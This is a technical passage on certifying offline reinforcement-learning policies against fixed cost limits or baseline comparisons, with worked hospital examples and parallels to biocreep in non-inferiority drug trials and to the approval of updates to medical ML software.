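When a procedure that certifies cost below a fixed limit returns "No solution found", it doesn't specify which policy to run. The failure probability δ covers the policy that the procedure returns, not the one that stays in use when it returns nothing. Suppose a hospital's limit is 10, its baseline costs 14, and the procedure certifies a new policy for 30% of the sets of logs it might receive. For the other 70%, the baseline stays in use, so the hospital exceeds the limit at least 70% of the time even though the procedure's guarantee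 holds. If the baseline cost 6 and δ were 0.05, the hospital would exceed the limit at most 5% of the time.

Failing to find a policy within the limit is more useful to know when the activity can stop, as when a company can withdraw an advertisement. A hospital can't stop treating sepsis, but the failed search is still a reason to run a trial or adopt another hospital's protocol.

Wei and colleagues' theorem applies to any reference policy that the logs cover, so the fallback can be a policy other than the one that produced the logs, such as a written guideline that clinicians often follow. If the analyst can certify that the guideline's cost is below the limit, the guideline can serve as the fallback under both constraints.

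Keeping the baseline also leads to more harm when the new policy is better. In the two-action example, the new policy causes harm in 18.5% of cases and the baseline in 19%. With 330 records, the relative test rejects the new policy about half the time. At a hospital that makes 100,000 such decisions a year, each year of delay after a rejection results in about 500 avoidable harms. Another year of baseline logs would probably be enough to show that the new policy is better, because the baseline takes both actions.

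### Baselines that are too costly or too good

Suppose a regulator allows 10 infections per 1,000 patients and a hospital's current practice causes 14. Current practice passes the relative test without any logs, because it is no worse than itself, but it still exceeds the regulator's limit.

Wei and colleagues argue that when risky behavior is intolerable, people can collect data only with policies that meet every safety requirement. Baselines would then rarely exceed the limit, but the argument doesn't apply to all logs. A regulator may lower the limit after a hospital has made its records, and much routine practice developed before anyone set a limit.

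Suppose a second hospital causes only 2 infections per 1,000. A new policy there would cause 3 and shorten the average stay by two days. It fails the relative test at ζ = 0, even though 3 is far below the regulator's limit of 10. The same policy would pass easily at the first hospital, so the relative constraint is stricter for the hospital that already has fewer infections.

A tolerance of one infection per 1,000 would let the second hospital adopt the policy. But choosing that tolerance means deciding how many extra infections a shorter stay is worth. That is the same kind of judgement as choosing a limit, so a positive ζ makes the relative constraint less convenient.

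### Averages that hide a group

Both constraints apply to average cost, so a policy can pass while some people do much worse. Suppose the baseline costs 10 for every patient. The new policy costs 8 for the 80% of patients under 70 and 16 for the rest. Its average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 16 = 9.6, so it would pass both the baseline comparison and a fixed limit of 12, even though it raises costs for older patients by 60%.

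The analyst can run a separate test for each group. The baseline satisfies the relative constraint in every group, but it may exceed a fixed limit in one group while meeting it in the others. The main drawback of separate tests is that they need more data. If a group makes up 20% of patients, its test needs about five times as many logs in total as a test on everyone with the same slack and noise.

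The multi-objective form of SPIBB gives some of this protection automatically. Satija and colleagues' guarantee applies to each starting state, so if the state records a patient's age, it applies to older patients separately. Their tolerance also applies to each state separately, and at the settings they used, it was too large to rule out serious harm.

A relative test for each group also allows any inequality in the baseline to persist. If the baseline's cost is 5 for younger patients and 15 for older ones, a policy that leaves both costs unchanged passes the test for both groups. The same policy would fail a fixed limit of 10 for each group.

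### Unknown baselines

A hospital can let its clinicians keep choosing doses without knowing how likely they are to choose each one. But importance weights and the copying rule both depend on those probabilities, so if nobody knows them, the analyst has to estimate them from the logs.

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* extends the SPIBB guarantee to this case. The estimate is the share of visits to each state in which the logs contain each action. If the original method has tolerance ζ and failure probability δ, the paper's theorem gives a tolerance relative to the true baseline of

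ζ + (2R_max/(1 − γ)) · √((3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2N)),

with failure probability δ + 2δ′. R_max is the largest reward or cost of a step, N is the number of trajectories, and the analyst chooses δ′.

With 100 states, 4 actions, δ′ = 0.025 and 10,000 trajectories, the added tolerance is about half of the maximum value R_max/(1 − γ). Reducing it to a tenth of that maximum takes about 243,000 trajectories. Making SPIBB more cautious doesn't help, because the added tolerance remains even if the new policy copies the estimated baseline exactly. The proof also relies on an unproved claim that using the same logs to estimate the baseline and to measure its visits can only make the two agree more closely.

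One experiment in the same paper uses a simulated helicopter with continuous states, where the true baseline scored 2.27 on average. A neural network trained to imitate the baseline scored 1.47 with 3,000 logged steps and 1.88 with 10,000, so using it as the fallback would have been clearly worse than using the true baseline.

SPIBB recovered much of this loss. The next table shows the share of 1,000 datasets for which the new policy beat the true baseline's average score.

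| Method and baseline it used | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 93% | 99% |
| SPIBB, neural estimate | 58% | 97% |
| Soft SPIBB, true baseline | 99% | 100% |
| Soft SPIBB, neural estimate | 76% | 99.6% |

With the smaller datasets, using an estimate of the baseline raised SPIBB's failure rate from 7% to 42%. In these cases, leaving the actual baseline running would be safer than returning a policy built from the estimate.

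### Logs from several policies

Satija and colleagues assume that one known baseline produced all the logs, and they leave logs from several unknown policies to future work. Hospital records, however, usually come from many doctors. Suppose doctors A and B each treated half of the patients, with an average cost of 10 for A's patients and 20 for B's, so the pooled average is 15. A new policy with an average cost of 14 improves on the pooled average, but A's patients may be worse off if it replaces both doctors.

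Choosing the best doctor as the reference creates other problems. If ten doctors all have a true cost of 10 and the standard error of each average is 1, the lowest average will be about 8.5. A test against 8.5 would tend to reject a new policy with a true cost of 9, even though that policy is better than all ten doctors. The doctor with the lowest average may also have treated healthier patients, and then no other policy could match that average across all the hospital's patients.

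Wei and colleagues suggest imitating the logs when no reference policy is available. If the logs combine several doctors' decisions, the imitation resembles the group as a whole rather than any one doctor. This is a reasonable reference if the hospital assigns patients to doctors at random and wants to do no worse than its current average. The analyst should state which reference the certificate uses, because "no worse than current practice" could mean any of these.

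### Repeated updates

If each certified policy becomes the next baseline, the tolerance ζ and the failure probability δ both add up over the rounds. With ζ = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, ten rounds could raise the two-action baseline's cost from 0.19 to 0.24, and the chance of accepting at least one bad policy could be as high as 0.5. That chance would be about 0.4 if the errors were independent and every round tested a policy exactly at the threshold.

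Smaller increases also add up. With enough logs, a policy whose true excess is 0.0025 passes almost every time, and ten such policies in a row raise the cost by 0.025. With ζ = 0, only errors can raise the cost, but each error still loosens the standard for the next round.

The analyst could divide both allowances by ten, using ζ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.005 in each round. For the two-action policy, whose cost is 0.005 below the baseline's, this raises the number of records from about 80 to about 670 per round under the normal approximation. The analyst would also have to decide the number of rounds in advance.

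### The same problem in drug trials

Medical statisticians call this kind of drift biocreep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a chosen margin, which corresponds to ζ. If a slightly worse drug passes and becomes the standard for the next trial, quality can decline over successive trials.

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, examined the margins in 174 trials. For trials with a yes/no outcome, the median margin allowed the new treatment's success rate to be 10 percentage points lower than the standard's. They then simulated each trial, assuming that 69% of new treatments were worse than the standard. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were worse, and in 64% of the trials, more than half were.

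These numbers show what the margins would allow, not what happened to patients. Gladstone and Vach also cite two surveys of actual trials, one of them their own, in which the average difference between new and standard treatments was close to zero. They accept that it may be more realistic to assume that only half of new treatments are worse. Under that assumption, the trials would reduce the share of worse treatments from 50% to 36% on average. The evidence supports the concern about wide margins but doesn't establish that treatments have declined.

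Learned policies may be at greater risk than drugs. A drug company seldom gains from making a drug less effective, although it may accept some loss of effectiveness for fewer side effects or a lower price. An algorithm that maximizes reward will use up the tolerance in every round where extra cost brings extra reward.

Staff who ignore the assigned policy in live tests add to the risk of accepting a worse one. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients cross over to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because the two groups then look more alike than the treatments are.

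Regulators respond mainly by tying the margin to the standard drug's proven effect. Gladstone and Vach describe two margins in the American and European guidelines. One aims to preserve part of the standard drug's advantage over placebo, typically at least half, and the other is the largest loss that doctors consider clinically acceptable. The trial should use the narrower one. FDAnews reports in *FDA Finalizes Non-inferiority Trial Guidelines, Withdraws Antimicrobial Recommendations* (2016) that the FDA also wants the comparison drug to have a well-defined effect.

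This remedy works over several trials only if each margin is based on the original evidence. Suppose drug A cures 20 more patients per 100 than placebo, so preserving half of that advantage gives a margin of 10. Drug B cures 9 fewer than A, and drug C cures 9 fewer than B. Both could pass a large enough trial against their predecessor, yet C cures only 2 more per 100 than placebo. If C had to preserve half of A's original advantage, it would need to cure at least 10 more per 100 than placebo, which is at most 1 fewer than B.

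*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparison drug's placebo-controlled trials. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* proposes using the same high-quality comparison drug in every trial. *Through the looking glass* explains that the European regulator suggests including a placebo group wherever possible. This is often unethical when a proven treatment exists.

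Using one comparison drug throughout corresponds to keeping the first baseline policy as the reference. Requiring a minimum advantage over placebo is closer to a fixed limit, because the standard stays the same when a new treatment replaces the old one.

Gladstone and Vach object that the two official margins aren't meant to prevent average decline. They propose a third margin, narrow enough that fewer than half of the treatments that pass would be worse than the standard, even if 69% of the treatments entering trials were worse.

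### Keeping the first baseline

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated repeated updates to diagnostic software and measured its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version had to be better on at least one measure and no more than 0.05 worse on the other. They compared rules that tested each proposal against different earlier versions, and ran every simulation 50 times.

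In one simulation, each proposal was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated from one proposal to the next. In a second, the proposals improved for fifteen steps and then alternately worsened and improved. In a third, each proposal was 0.04 better on both measures than the version in use. The next table gives the final sensitivity in the first two simulations and the average sensitivity over time in the third.

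| Reference for each test | Worsening proposals | Alternating proposals | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| First version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.779 |
| All approved versions | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.753 |

Testing against the current version led to a loss of 0.073 in the first simulation, more than the 0.05 that a single test allows. Testing against the first version prevented most of that loss. But in the second simulation, testing against the first version allowed the software to lose much of its earlier improvement, because a new version could be far worse than the current one and still be better than the first.

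Testing against all approved versions avoided both problems but was slower to adopt large improvements. Feng and colleagues limited the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 steps, because a limit on the total over all time would eventually stop almost all updates. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic updates in between.

These simulations are easier than updating a treatment policy because the researchers could run every version of the software on the same new patients, and they excluded software that prescribes treatment. A treatment policy's newest logs come from its latest version. As later policies differ more from the first baseline, the new logs may cover that baseline poorly, and the baseline's own logs may be out of date.

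An analyst can avoid most direct comparisons with the first baseline by adding up the bounds from each round. If policy 0 is the first baseline and U_i is an upper bound on the cost of policy i minus that of policy i − 1, the cost of the latest policy, k, exceeds that of the first baseline by at most U_1 + U_2 + … + U_k. If three rounds give bounds of −0.004, −0.002 and +0.005, the total is −0.001, so the third policy is no worse than the first baseline, although it may be worse than the second policy.

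Each comparison in this sum is between two similar policies and uses recent logs, which keeps the noise low. If each of the k bounds fails with probability at most δ/k, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. The sum is valid only if the difference between each pair of policies stays the same over time. If patients or equipment change, the analyst has to repeat the earlier comparisons.

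Keeping the first baseline doesn't correct a bad starting point, because every later policy can cost as much as the first.

### Combined rules

An organization can use the baseline and the limit together. In the next table, the limit L is 10, the tolerance ζ is 0, and the minimum improvement η is 1.

| Rule | Highest cost allowed if the baseline costs 6 | Highest cost allowed if the baseline costs 14 | When the baseline is a valid answer |
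|---|---|---|---|
| Relative constraint only | 6 | 14 | Always |
| Fixed limit only | 10 | 10 | When it costs at most L |
| Both constraints | 6 | 10 | When it costs at most L |
| The looser constraint | 10 | 14 | Always |
| The limit, or an improvement of at least η | 10 | 13 | When it costs at most L |

Requiring both constraints is the most cautious rule. It protects patients from a policy that stays within the fixed limit but is worse than current practice. However, the new policy must still match a good baseline even when the limit would allow a higher cost, and when the baseline exceeds the limit, the procedure may return "no solution found".

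The looser rule gives a good baseline room to trade some cost for reward, and it always leaves the baseline as a valid answer. Wei and colleagues state one of their results in this form. If the algorithm knew the distribution of the data exactly and could represent every policy's values, the new policy's normalized cost would be at most

max(L̄, J̄_c(π_b)) + 1/λ,

where λ is the penalty on excess cost. Their algorithm doesn't use the room that this formula allows, because it penalizes any cost above the behavior policy's, even when that cost is below the limit.

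The looser rule does not require a new policy to improve on a bad baseline. If the rule includes a positive tolerance ζ, costs can also rise from one policy to the next. With ζ = 0.5, a baseline exactly at the limit of 10 could be followed by policies costing 10.5, 11 and so on. Setting ζ to zero prevents this.

Requiring improvement only when the baseline exceeds the limit adds the missing pressure to reduce cost, but in a simple version of this rule, the allowed cost drops abruptly once the baseline passes the limit. With a limit of 10 and η = 1, a new policy could cost 10 if the baseline cost 9.9, but only 9.1 if the baseline cost 10.1. The version in the table avoids this drop by accepting any policy that either meets the limit or improves on the baseline by at least η. Starting from a cost of 14, four successful rounds would bring it down to 10 or less.

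For this version and for the looser rule, the analyst doesn't need to know whether the baseline's cost is above or below the limit. Either of two certificates is enough to accept a policy. A policy that breaks the combined rule breaks both underlying constraints, so running each test at δ/2 keeps the overall failure probability at δ. This requires about 40% more records.

If the baseline's cost is 14 and a new policy's is 12, requiring an improvement of at least 1 reduces the slack from 2 to 1. Certifying that improvement takes about four times as many records as certifying "no worse than the baseline". If the logs can't support the stronger claim, the baseline stays in use even though it doesn't meet the improvement requirement, and someone has to decide whether to allow that.
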